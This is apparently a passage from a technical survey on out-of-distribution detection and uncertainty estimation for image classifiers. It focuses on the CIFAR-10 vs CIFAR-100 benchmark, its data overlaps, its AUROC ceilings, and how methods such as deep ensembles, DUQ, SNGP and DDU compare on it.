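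These duplicates are copies within one dataset, so they do not make CIFAR-100 images any more similar to CIFAR-10. They can still raise the AUROC a little, because the detector will score a CIFAR-10 test image as clearly ID if the classifier was trained on a near-copy of it. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90%, and the 3.3% of test images that have duplicates would otherwise have been typical. If duplication made each of them score as more ID than every CIFAR-100 image, the AUROC would rise by 3.3% of the missing ten points, or about 0.3 points.

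The CIFAR-100 duplicates are harmless unless a method trains on CIFAR-100. If it uses labelled CIFAR-100 training images as known outliers, a tenth of the test images have a duplicate among the possible training examples.

Outlier exposure with 80 Million Tiny Images has a larger version of the same problem, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from that collection. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a clean-up that removed near-copies as well as the CIFAR images themselves. It dropped every picture within a small pixel distance of a CIFAR test image, then searched a wider radius for more near-copies. That removed about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images, or an average of six for each CIFAR-100 test image. A network trained on those pictures as outliers would have learned to reject near-copies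 of its own test images.

### An audit for leaked training classes

A simpler benchmark error is to count a class that the classifier was trained on as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case discovered by accident. A detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, on a benchmark of scanned documents. The supposedly OOD class was memos, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the same detector reached 91.1%.

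The resulting test compares a linear classifier, trained with labels for which examples are OOD, with the better of two detectors that use only ID data, Mahalanobis distance and KNN. Both approaches use the same features. The network has already learned a leaked class as a class of its own, so the linear classifier separates it easily, but the detectors score it as similar to ID data. The test therefore flags a setting when the linear classifier reaches at least 95% and the best detector stays below 65%. In 52 cases built to check it, the test flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate leaks and one of the 32 clean settings.

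Balachandran then ran it on 24 standard pairs, using a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. It flagged only one pair.

| Pair (ID first) | Network | Linear classifier with OOD labels | Best ID-only detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 92.6% | No |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Transformer | 97.1% | 97.0% | No |
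| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 63.5% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 97.7% | 91.9% | No |
| CIFAR-10 vs STL-10 | ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 80.3% | No |
| CIFAR-10 vs STL-10 | Transformer | 100.0% | 76.7% | No |

Balachandran judges the one flag a false alarm. The numbers support this, since both are within two points of their thresholds and the same pair passes on the transformer. The proposed explanation is that CIFAR-10's broad categories fall inside the region of feature space that CIFAR-100's finer classes already cover, which makes the pair hard even without a leak.

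So CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 passes the audit for trained classes in the OOD set, but this result reveals little about overlaps such as pickup trucks and vans. STL-10, another set of small photographs, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and still passes on both networks. If that much overlap doesn't make a dataset fail, a handful of overlapping classes out of a hundred won't either.

### Deriving the ceiling

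Let $e$ be the share of OOD images that a detector cannot tell from ID data, in the sense that their scores are spread exactly as the scores of ID images are. In a random pair, such an image gets the higher score half the time. If the detector is perfect on all the other OOD images, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-e)\cdot 1 + e\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{e}{2}$$

Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the test set, so each class that fully overlaps with CIFAR-10 lowers the highest possible score by 0.5 points. If all eight classes in the first table overlapped completely, that score would be 96%.

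The ceiling also drops if a share $m$ of the CIFAR-10 test images actually show foreign objects. A detector that correctly scores them as foreign loses another $m/2$, and the ceiling becomes $1-(e+m)/2$. One mislabelled image out of 10,000 lowers it by 0.005 percentage points, so the fox and the kangaroo have no visible effect on published scores. It would take a hundred such images to lower the ceiling as much as one overlapping class. Mix-ups inside CIFAR-100, such as a leopard labelled "tiger", have no effect because both classes are OOD.

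The formula also gives an upper bound on $e$ from a measured score, $e \le 2(1-\text{AUROC})$. Fort and colleagues' best fine-tuned transformer reached 98.5%, so at most about 3% of the CIFAR-100 images, or some 300, were indistinguishable from CIFAR-10 images to that model. The true number is probably lower, since ordinary mistakes also account for part of the missing 1.5 points. For a detector at 90%, the bound is 20%, which is too loose to be of much use.

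Labelled examples tighten the bound. When Fort and colleagues gave the fine-tuned transformer 100 labelled training images from each CIFAR-100 class, it reached 99.50%, which allows an overlap of at most 1%. The examples show the network how the datasets' makers defined the classes, for instance that CIFAR-10 excludes pickups. Most of the overlap in the first table therefore seems to come from labelling conventions, which a network can learn from examples that the ordinary test doesn't provide.

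The formula assumes that overlapping images score like a random ID image, but a leopard that passes for a cat scores like a cat. Balachandran's deliberate leaks show how individual CIFAR-10 classes score against the others. With Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet-50, a cat scored as more foreign than a test image from another CIFAR-10 class in 73% of pairs, and an automobile in only 25%. A CIFAR-100 class indistinguishable from cats would therefore have an AUROC of 71% (73% against the nine other classes and 50% against cats), which would lower the overall AUROC by about 0.3 points. A class indistinguishable from automobiles would lower it by about 0.7 points. By this estimate, buses and vans lower the score more than leopards do, and the formula's 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

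So $1-e/2$ is not strictly the highest score possible. A detector that ranked all cat images as more foreign than other ID images, but less foreign than anything clearly OOD, would lose only 0.05 points per cat-like class. The 3% bound also loosens, because it counts only OOD images that pass for typical ID data, and others could resemble ID images that already look odd.

Even so, the formula is useful for spotting scores that are too good. About 12% of the old Tiny ImageNet test set showed CIFAR-10 objects, so a detector that judged images only by the object shown should have scored near 94%. ODIN scored 99.8%, which means it was mostly separating the two image sources. That shortcut is much weaker on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, but a score close to 100% from a detector that has never seen CIFAR-100 would be just as suspicious.

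### How well people do

Fort and colleagues also sorted the images themselves. Their program showed 20 pictures at a time, each drawn with equal probability from the CIFAR-10 or the CIFAR-100 test set. The person clicked on every picture that seemed to belong to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then pressed a key for the next batch. There was no practice on training images, only the class names. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images:

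| Session | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 1,140 | 96.14% |
| 25 April | 1,700 | 95.67% |
| 27 April | 940 | 96.03% |

The average, weighted by the number of images, is 95.90%. The paper lists the experiment as CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, but the person is looking for CIFAR-10 objects, so the task is CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues note that this direction is easier for people because they have to remember ten classes instead of a hundred.

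The 96% figure is a rough estimate. The testers were researchers who knew the datasets and were writing a paper about them, and they do not claim it is the best a person can do. Sampling error alone is about 0.3 points over all the sessions, so the differences between sessions are not meaningful. The paper does not list which images the testers got wrong, but someone who mistakenly clicked on every picture from eight CIFAR-100 classes and sorted everything else correctly would score 96%.

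A bigger limitation is that people could only click an image or leave it alone, with no way to mark it as doubtful, whereas a detector's AUROC improves when it ranks doubtful images in the right order. The paper does not explain how the clicks became an AUROC, but if a click counted as 1 and no click as 0, the AUROC is the average of two accuracies, the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone.

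This makes the comparison with the transformer's 98.5% misleading. At a threshold that correctly flagged 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the transformer wrongly flagged 6.89% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its average accuracy on yes-or-no answers was therefore 94.1%, below the human figure. Another threshold might do better, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model or the people were more accurate in 2021.

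## What the pair tests in uncertainty methods

Many papers that report an AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 propose ways to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are, and detecting foreign images is not their main goal. The evidence that these estimates are good has to be indirect, because the correct uncertainty for an image isn't known. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) used two checks. The first was calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The second was whether uncertainty rises when the network receives images from a different dataset. CIFAR-100 has become a common choice for that dataset.

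### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. It is high for an input unlike those in the training set, and it falls if the network is retrained with that input included. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8, and more data does not reduce it.

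Several networks trained on the same task make it possible to split the two. Let $p_m(y \mid x)$ be the class probabilities from network $m$ of $M$, let $\bar p$ be their average, and let $H$ be the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p(y \mid x)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(y;\omega \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m(y \mid x)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

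The total is called the predictive entropy. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label $y$ and the network weights $\omega$, and it measures how much the networks disagree. Here are four invented images and four networks that choose only between cat and dog:

| Image | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
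| Blurry animal | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fox | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Wolf | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The blurry animal and the fox have the same total uncertainty, and only the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts shows that the first is ambiguous and the second unfamiliar. Each network's prediction also has much lower entropy for the fox than for the blurry animal. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble has similar predictive entropy on two inputs but clearly higher mutual information on one, some of its members must have lower entropy on that input. A single network's entropy is therefore an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty.

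The wolf is difficult to detect as out-of-distribution because all four networks confidently classify it as a dog, giving it the same uncertainty as the clear cat.

### The inference from detection to uncertainty

The test is based on the idea that good epistemic uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs. CIFAR-100 images are unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, so researchers infer that a method that separates the two sets better has better epistemic uncertainty. They still rely on this reasoning. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and treats strong detection as a sign of good epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says epistemic uncertainty should be low inside the training set and high outside it.

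The claim that uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs has some theory behind it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (a different team from the one behind the energy score), treat prediction as a game against nature. The model can learn the label distribution inside its training domain and knows nothing about it outside. To keep the worst possible loss as small as it can be, the model should predict

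$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in}) \, P(\text{in}) + p_{\text{uniform}}(y) \, P(\text{out})$$

The formula gives the model's ordinary prediction inside the training domain and equal probability to every class outside it. The result holds for the Brier score (a squared-error loss) and log loss, among others. But the formula needs $P(\text{in})$, the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, which a classifier cannot learn directly from labelled images alone. Applying the idea to a wolf is also odd, because none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct. More CIFAR-10 data could make the networks agree about the wolf without making any of them right.

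Whether CIFAR-100 images are unfamiliar to a model trained on CIFAR-10 depends on what "unfamiliar" means. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected high uncertainty because inputs from a different dataset "would be far away from the training data". That describes house numbers well, but CIFAR-100 images come from the same collection as CIFAR-10, have nearly the same pixel statistics, and include a few overlapping classes. Only the object is new, and it is often similar to one in CIFAR-10. Some CIFAR-10 test images are also unusual, so a good epistemic score might well be higher for a strange photograph of a bird than for an ordinary photograph of a wolf, which would count as an error in the AUROC.

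The weakest step is the conclusion, because a score can separate the two sets without measuring epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes an easy way to do this, which is to give the network an extra output and tune it to be high on OOD images. Such a network would probably do very well on the datasets it was tuned on and fail on others. Nobody would offer that output as an uncertainty estimate, and the benchmark's rules forbid it, but it shows that we cannot tell what a score measures from its AUROC alone.

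Mukhoti and colleagues scored the same five-network ensembles on the pair in two ways. Mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, reached an AUROC of 91.33%, while predictive entropy, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty, reached 92.13%. A higher AUROC on the pair therefore doesn't always mean a better measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their explanation is that CIFAR-10 is a curated dataset with few ambiguous images, so including aleatoric uncertainty does little harm. On messier data, ambiguous in-distribution images would get high entropy and look out-of-distribution.

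### How four methods produce a score

Deep ensembles are the simplest of these methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several copies of a network, five by default, each with different random initial weights and the data in a different order. They average the class probabilities and usually use the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score. Every network trains on the full dataset. Training each one on a random resample of the data, as some older ensemble methods do, made results worse, and a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. The idea is that training makes the networks' predictions agree on images like those in the training set but lets them differ on other images.

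Five networks cost five times as much to train and run, so other groups looked for a score from a single network. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It removes the softmax layer and gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$, a point that acts as the class's centre. With $f(x)$ the network's features, $W_c$ a learned matrix for each class, $n$ the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ a length scale, the match between an image and a class is

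$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right)$$

Training moves each image's features towards the centroid of its own class and away from the others. The predicted class is the one with the nearest centroid (the largest $K_c$), and the uncertainty is the distance to that centroid. A CIFAR-100 wolf image whose features are far from all ten CIFAR-10 centroids can then be treated as belonging to none of the ten classes, which a softmax cannot express.

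A network may map unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones, since nothing in the training loss discourages it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. To prevent it in their method, DUQ, they add a penalty that keeps the output from responding too little or too much to small changes in the input. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with a ResNet-18, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. A five-network ensemble reached an AUROC of 93.3%. They concede that they cannot fully explain why the penalty works, and that DUQ has no formal way to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

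Liu, Lin and colleagues built the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) around a property they call distance awareness, meaning that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier lacks it. Its confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundaries between classes, so an image can be far from all the training data and still get a confident label. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance is small near training examples and rises to a maximum far from them. The variance then shrinks the logits:

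$$\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda \, \text{var}(x)}}$$

with $\lambda$ usually set to $\pi/8$. High variance pulls the class probabilities towards equality.

SNGP also uses spectral normalization, which caps the size of each weight matrix so that distances in the hidden layers still reflect distances between images. Networks such as ResNets consist of blocks that output $x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in $x$, with $\alpha$ below 1, one block multiplies any distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$, a distance may have shrunk a thousandfold or grown 58-fold. The theory also needs a cap below 1, but the extended SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), used a cap of 6 for its Wide ResNets because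 a tight cap on convolutional layers hurts accuracy.

Mukhoti and colleagues asked how much of this machinery is necessary. Their deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps spectral normalization and the ordinary softmax layer. After training, they fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and measure how densely the training data fills the region around a new image:

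$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $z$ is the image's feature vector and $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, but only for images whose density is high enough. The density is closely related to the Mahalanobis score, except that each class has its own covariance matrix and the features come from a network with spectral normalization.

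### Results on the pair

The usual figures for ensembles and DUQ on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 come from the SNGP and DDU papers, which ran these older methods as baselines. All the results below use a Wide ResNet-28-10.

| | Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020 | Extended version, 2022 | Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metric** | AUPR | AUROC | AUROC |
| **Score** | Dempster-Shafer | Maximum softmax probability | Each method's own |
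| **Training runs** | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Plain network | 83.5% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| DUQ | 85.4% | – | 85.9% |
| SNGP | 90.5% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| DDU | – | – | 91.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.8% (10 networks) | 91.4% (10 networks) | 92.1% (5 networks) |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | – | 92.0% | – |

The 2020 column cannot be compared with the other two because AUPR and AUROC are different quantities. The plain networks of 2020 and 2022 classify CIFAR-10 almost equally well (96.0% and 95.8%), but the 2020 network has an AUPR of 83.5% and the 2022 network an AUROC of 89.3%. Part of that gap may also come from the 2020 experiments' use of the Dempster-Shafer score, which, like energy, depends on the total evidence in the logits.

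Methods can be safely compared only within a column, and their rankings differ between columns. In 2020 SNGP beat the ten-network ensemble by 1.7 points. In the 2022 version of the same work, with the same architecture and number of runs, the ensemble beat SNGP by 1.2 points. DUQ scored higher than the plain network in 2020 but lower in the runs by Mukhoti and colleagues. Liu, Lin and colleagues chose the Dempster-Shafer score because it worked better for distance-aware models, so it may have favoured SNGP. If changing the score and metric can reverse the order of two methods, their order on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 is weak evidence about which gives better uncertainty estimates.

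Tests of SNGP's separate parts also gave different results in its 2020 and 2022 papers. In 2020, the Gaussian process layer alone got an AUPR of 88.7%, and adding spectral normalization raised it to 90.5%, which supports the theory that both parts matter. In 2022, the layer alone and the full method both got an AUROC of 90.2%.

The 2022 paper argues that ensembles add uncertainty mainly near the boundaries between classes and barely change confidence far from the data. This could explain why they do well on this pair in particular, since near-OOD images probably fall near a boundary more often than house numbers do. In that paper, the ensemble beats SNGP on CIFAR-100 and loses to it on SVHN (94.7% against 96.0%), which fits this explanation. But Mukhoti and colleagues found the ensemble ahead on SVHN, with 97.7% against 94.0% for SNGP.

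### Doubt about the label and doubt about the origin

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the use of a classifier's logits or features to detect out-of-distribution images. A logit-based score measures doubt about which of the known labels fits an image, and a feature-based score measures how unusual the image's features are. Neither measures whether the image comes from another distribution. The scores often give the correct result anyway, but Li and colleagues argue that a better score cannot fix this mismatch, because training a classifier does not require it to learn what distinguishes its own classes from everything else.

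Logit-based scores can mistake in-distribution images for OOD ones, and OOD images for in-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that could each supply the label, so networks are unsure about them even though they are ordinary in-distribution images. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images of a set of unseen ImageNet classes was only about 60%. A small network trained on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

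Their example for feature-based scores is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can distinguish cats from trucks using features that any furry animal has, so its training doesn't require it to learn the difference between cats and dogs.

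van Amersfoort and colleagues had made much the same point in 2020 with a simpler example. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of the first of two measurements, and both measurements usually lie within a few units of zero. A perfect classifier ignores the second measurement. If it then gets the input (1, 1000), it answers without hesitation. Whether it should object depends on what the second number is. An abnormal medical reading matters, while the temperature on a distant planet doesn't, and the training labels contain nothing that would settle which it is.

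The three-class experiment uses no CIFAR-100 images and is more extreme than the usual test. A ten-class network must learn to tell cats from dogs and deer from horses, which should give it richer features than a three-class network, and plain networks do reach about 89% on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100. But a ten-class network never has to tell a cat from a leopard, and leopards are the class on which the baseline of Winkens and colleagues did worse than random guessing. The failure that Li and colleagues describe therefore does appear for some classes in CIFAR-100.

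### The oracle classifier

Li and colleagues also estimated how much of a detector's error comes from the features. They trained a linear classifier to separate labelled ID and OOD images using features from four networks trained on ImageNet, then tested it on unseen images. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector never has those labels. If the oracle reaches only 90%, they count the missing ten points as irreducible error, meaning that no score computed from the same features could recover them.

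A second experiment tested the effect of features that carry no useful signal. Reducing the feature vectors to the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so they cannot be chosen in advance. Detection improved only slowly with scale. The largest model tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on the unseen ImageNet classes.

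"Irreducible" is a little too strong a word for the oracle's error. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, while a nearest-neighbour detector could in principle find an out-of-distribution cluster surrounded by in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance. The error is also measured on one network's features, and a different network may have better ones.

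Li and colleagues did not run the oracle on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, but Balachandran's audit for leaked classes contains nearly the same experiment. By their reasoning, its results imply an irreducible error on this pair of about six points for the ResNet-50 and three for the transformer, while a better score could recover at most 1.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. Balachandran fine-tuned both networks, which helps because broad pretraining reduces the problem, as Li and colleagues accept. For networks like these, a new score could gain very little, and further progress would have to come from changing the features.

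### What more data does to epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues separately argue against using epistemic uncertainty for detection, because it shrinks as training data grows. With unlimited images of the ten classes, a network's weights would be settled and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but a wolf would still be out of distribution, so the two cannot be the same thing. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks using the frozen features of a ResNet-18. As the number of training images rose, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as good as with an ordinary layer.

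The argument is sound for a model with a fixed set of weights that the data can determine, but it does not cover every model. In a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on distance, the variance far from the training data stays at its maximum however much data there is elsewhere. SNGP imitates such a process with 1,024 random features. It is therefore a finite model, and unlimited data would in principle determine its weights too. A wolf is also not far from the training data, so extra dogs could well reduce the variance around it.

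Feature density, which DDU relies on, has a related weakness, because a model that fits the training data better is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsened its fit to the ID data by moving its covariance step by step towards a trivial one. Detection improved at every step.

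### Replies to the misspecification argument

A plain network scores 89% on the pair, but it would score about 50% if doubt about the label were unrelated to whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. The two are different quantities, but one can serve as a proxy for the other because they are correlated. Li and colleagues grant that detectors sometimes get reasonable results, but argue that the correlation depends on the data. It should be strong on CIFAR-10, where each picture has one prominent object.

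A stronger defence of the pair is that researchers use it to choose between methods, which all face the same images and the same mismatch. A score of 92% can be an imperfect measure of uncertainty and still be useful if the method with better uncertainty usually scores higher. But this works only if the mismatch affects all methods alike, and the lead of predictive entropy over mutual information suggests that it doesn't. Results for outlier exposure also raise doubts. Li and colleagues found that it improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most datasets with new classes, but cut its accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of the ten familiar classes. Such a network scores better by being unsure about unusual images in general, including those it should recognise.

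An independent test would show whether the comparisons can be trusted. Active learning is a natural one, because it uses epistemic uncertainty directly. A network starts with a few labelled images, requests labels for those it is most uncertain about, and trains again. If its uncertainty reflects missing knowledge, it should learn faster. Mukhoti and colleagues counted how many labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset each method needed to reach 90% accuracy:

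| Uncertainty used to pick images | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one network | 245 |
| Predictive entropy of a three-network ensemble | 185 |
| DDU's feature density | 160 |
| Mutual information of a three-network ensemble | 155 |

As on the CIFAR pair, DDU and ensembles beat a plain network, but mutual information now beats predictive entropy. With 60 ambiguous digits mixed in for every clear one, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the plain network never got past 50% because it kept selecting digits that nobody could label. The comparison is loose because the networks and data differ from those in the CIFAR test. It suggests that the pair can separate poor uncertainty estimates from good ones, but can't rank good ones that are close in quality.

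### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly kept the test but drawn narrower conclusions from it. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compared three epistemic measures, each built on a different loss function, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. Mutual information, which comes from log loss, detected OOD images best. This does not contradict the result of Mukhoti and colleagues, because the comparison left out total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found the same ranking, but concluded that the best measure depends on the task. For deciding when to abstain from a prediction, it is the one that matches the task's loss. For OOD detection, it is usually mutual information, though that can depend on the shift and the set-up. On this view, an AUROC on the pair shows which measure suits OOD detection, but not which is best in general.

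A few papers answer Li and colleagues directly. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) works with credal sets, which are sets of class-probability vectors that should widen when the model has less information. It reports the objection that such uncertainty concerns the labels and does not claim to resolve it. It argues that its method, unlike ensembles, explicitly compares each test image with the training data. This addresses part of the objection, but if the comparison uses a classifier's features, it still misses whatever the classifier learned to ignore.

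Evidential methods have performed poorly. An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. The "evidence" for each class controls how narrow the distribution is, and low total evidence is supposed to signal epistemic uncertainty. *probly* (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with two near-OOD and two far-OOD datasets and three runs each. Two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, were among the worst, as they had been on another task. *probly* takes this as support for recent critiques that question whether evidential methods represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

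This use of the test is more defensible than the usual one. If good epistemic uncertainty should separate familiar from foreign images, failure to separate them counts against a method, whereas success can have other causes. Failure still doesn't prove that the method's uncertainty is poor, because it could have sensible uncertainty about the ten CIFAR-10 labels and still confidently mislabel wolves, a CIFAR-100 class. The result also comes from ImageNet, so rankings on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 could differ.

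## What an AUROC on this pair shows and what it hides

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, most papers quote the near-OOD scores of Zhang and colleagues. These are ResNet-18 averages that include Tiny ImageNet, so they are not scores on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) follows the same protocol but lists results for each dataset separately. *RankOOD* (2025) does this for the reverse pairing. The table combines the three sources and gives AUROC in per cent.

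| Detector | CIFAR-10 classifier, near-OOD average | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 alone | CIFAR-100 classifier, near-OOD average | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 88.03 | – | 80.27 | 78.47 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | – | 81.05 | 79.21 |
| Energy | 87.58 | – | 80.91 | – |
| K-nearest neighbours (KNN) | 90.64 | 89.73 | 80.18 | 77.02 |
| NAC | 90.93 | 89.83 | 75.94 | 72.02 |
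| KAN detector | 90.99 | 90.06 | 77.17 | 72.97 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | – | 88.30 | 76.70 |

CIFAR-100 is the harder of the two datasets in the average. Every post-hoc detector that Canevaro and colleagues list with an average above 80% scores 0.6 to 1.2 points lower on CIFAR-100 alone than its average. Their table omits MSP and energy, but if the same gap holds, both should score near 87% on CIFAR-100.

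Outlier exposure has by far the highest average AUROC over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, at 94.82%, but this average may be badly misleading. Zhang and colleagues took its training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appears in Tiny ImageNet, but the photographs come from the same source. In the reverse pairing, where the classifier is trained on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reaches 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet and only 76.70% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than MSP. If it also scores 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is about 89.8%, the same as KNN's. The 93.3% that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported on the pair had a similar advantage, because their outliers came from Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR-100 images.

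Newer post-hoc detectors have gained little on the standard ResNet-18. The KAN detector of Canevaro and colleagues trains a small extra network on the classifier's features. Each training update changes this network only near the training example, so comparing it with an untrained copy shows whether an image falls in a region that training changed. It beats KNN, a 2022 method, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, less than the variation between its own runs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scores an image by how sharply the energy function curves around the image's features. Averaged over all six OOD sets for CIFAR-10, this detector has an AUROC of 92.46% against KNN's 92.19%, but a slightly worse FPR95 (29.43% against 27.52%).

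Aathreya and Canavan (2024) report a much larger gain in *FlowCon*. They fit a density model to the classifier's features and reach 93.97% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 with their own ResNet-18, where MSP gets 86.45%. With a Wide ResNet, the same method gets 85.24%, below MSP's 86.47%, so the gain depends on the network.

### The reverse pairing

Swapping which dataset is in-distribution lowers MSP's average near-OOD AUROC by about eight points. Aathreya and Canavan tested only the two CIFAR datasets, in both directions, and found a gap of about ten points (86.45% against 76.53%). Their ResNet-18 classifies 94.3% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% on CIFAR-100.

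Accuracy matters because MSP measures doubt about the label, and a classifier is often in doubt about the familiar images it gets wrong. Every random pair in the AUROC contains one ID image, which the classifier either got right or got wrong. With $a$ for the accuracy, the AUROC therefore splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

$A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC computed with only the correctly classified ID images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ uses only the misclassified ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured both for 396 classifiers and found that MSP's median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 50%, so MSP typically cannot distinguish misclassified ID images from OOD images.

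Putting 50% into the formula gives an $A_{\text{right}}$ of 88.7% for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 85.0% for the reverse. Excluding the misclassified images therefore shrinks the ten-point gap to under four points, and the CIFAR-100 classifier's extra mistakes account for the other six. That share is sensitive to the assumed 50%, which comes from other OOD sets. At 40%, mistakes would account for nine of the ten points, and at 60% only four.

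The number of classes plausibly explains much of the rest. A hundred-class network sees a tenth as many images of each class, and similar classes share its probability, so it can have low confidence even when it is correct. This fits the maximum logit's results, which are half a point behind MSP when CIFAR-10 is the ID set and almost a point ahead when CIFAR-100 is. CIFAR-10 images are also close to a CIFAR-100 classifier's training data. Park and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which tends to be greater for OOD images. The largest curvature on near-OOD images was 6.1 times that on ID images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 2.2 times for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

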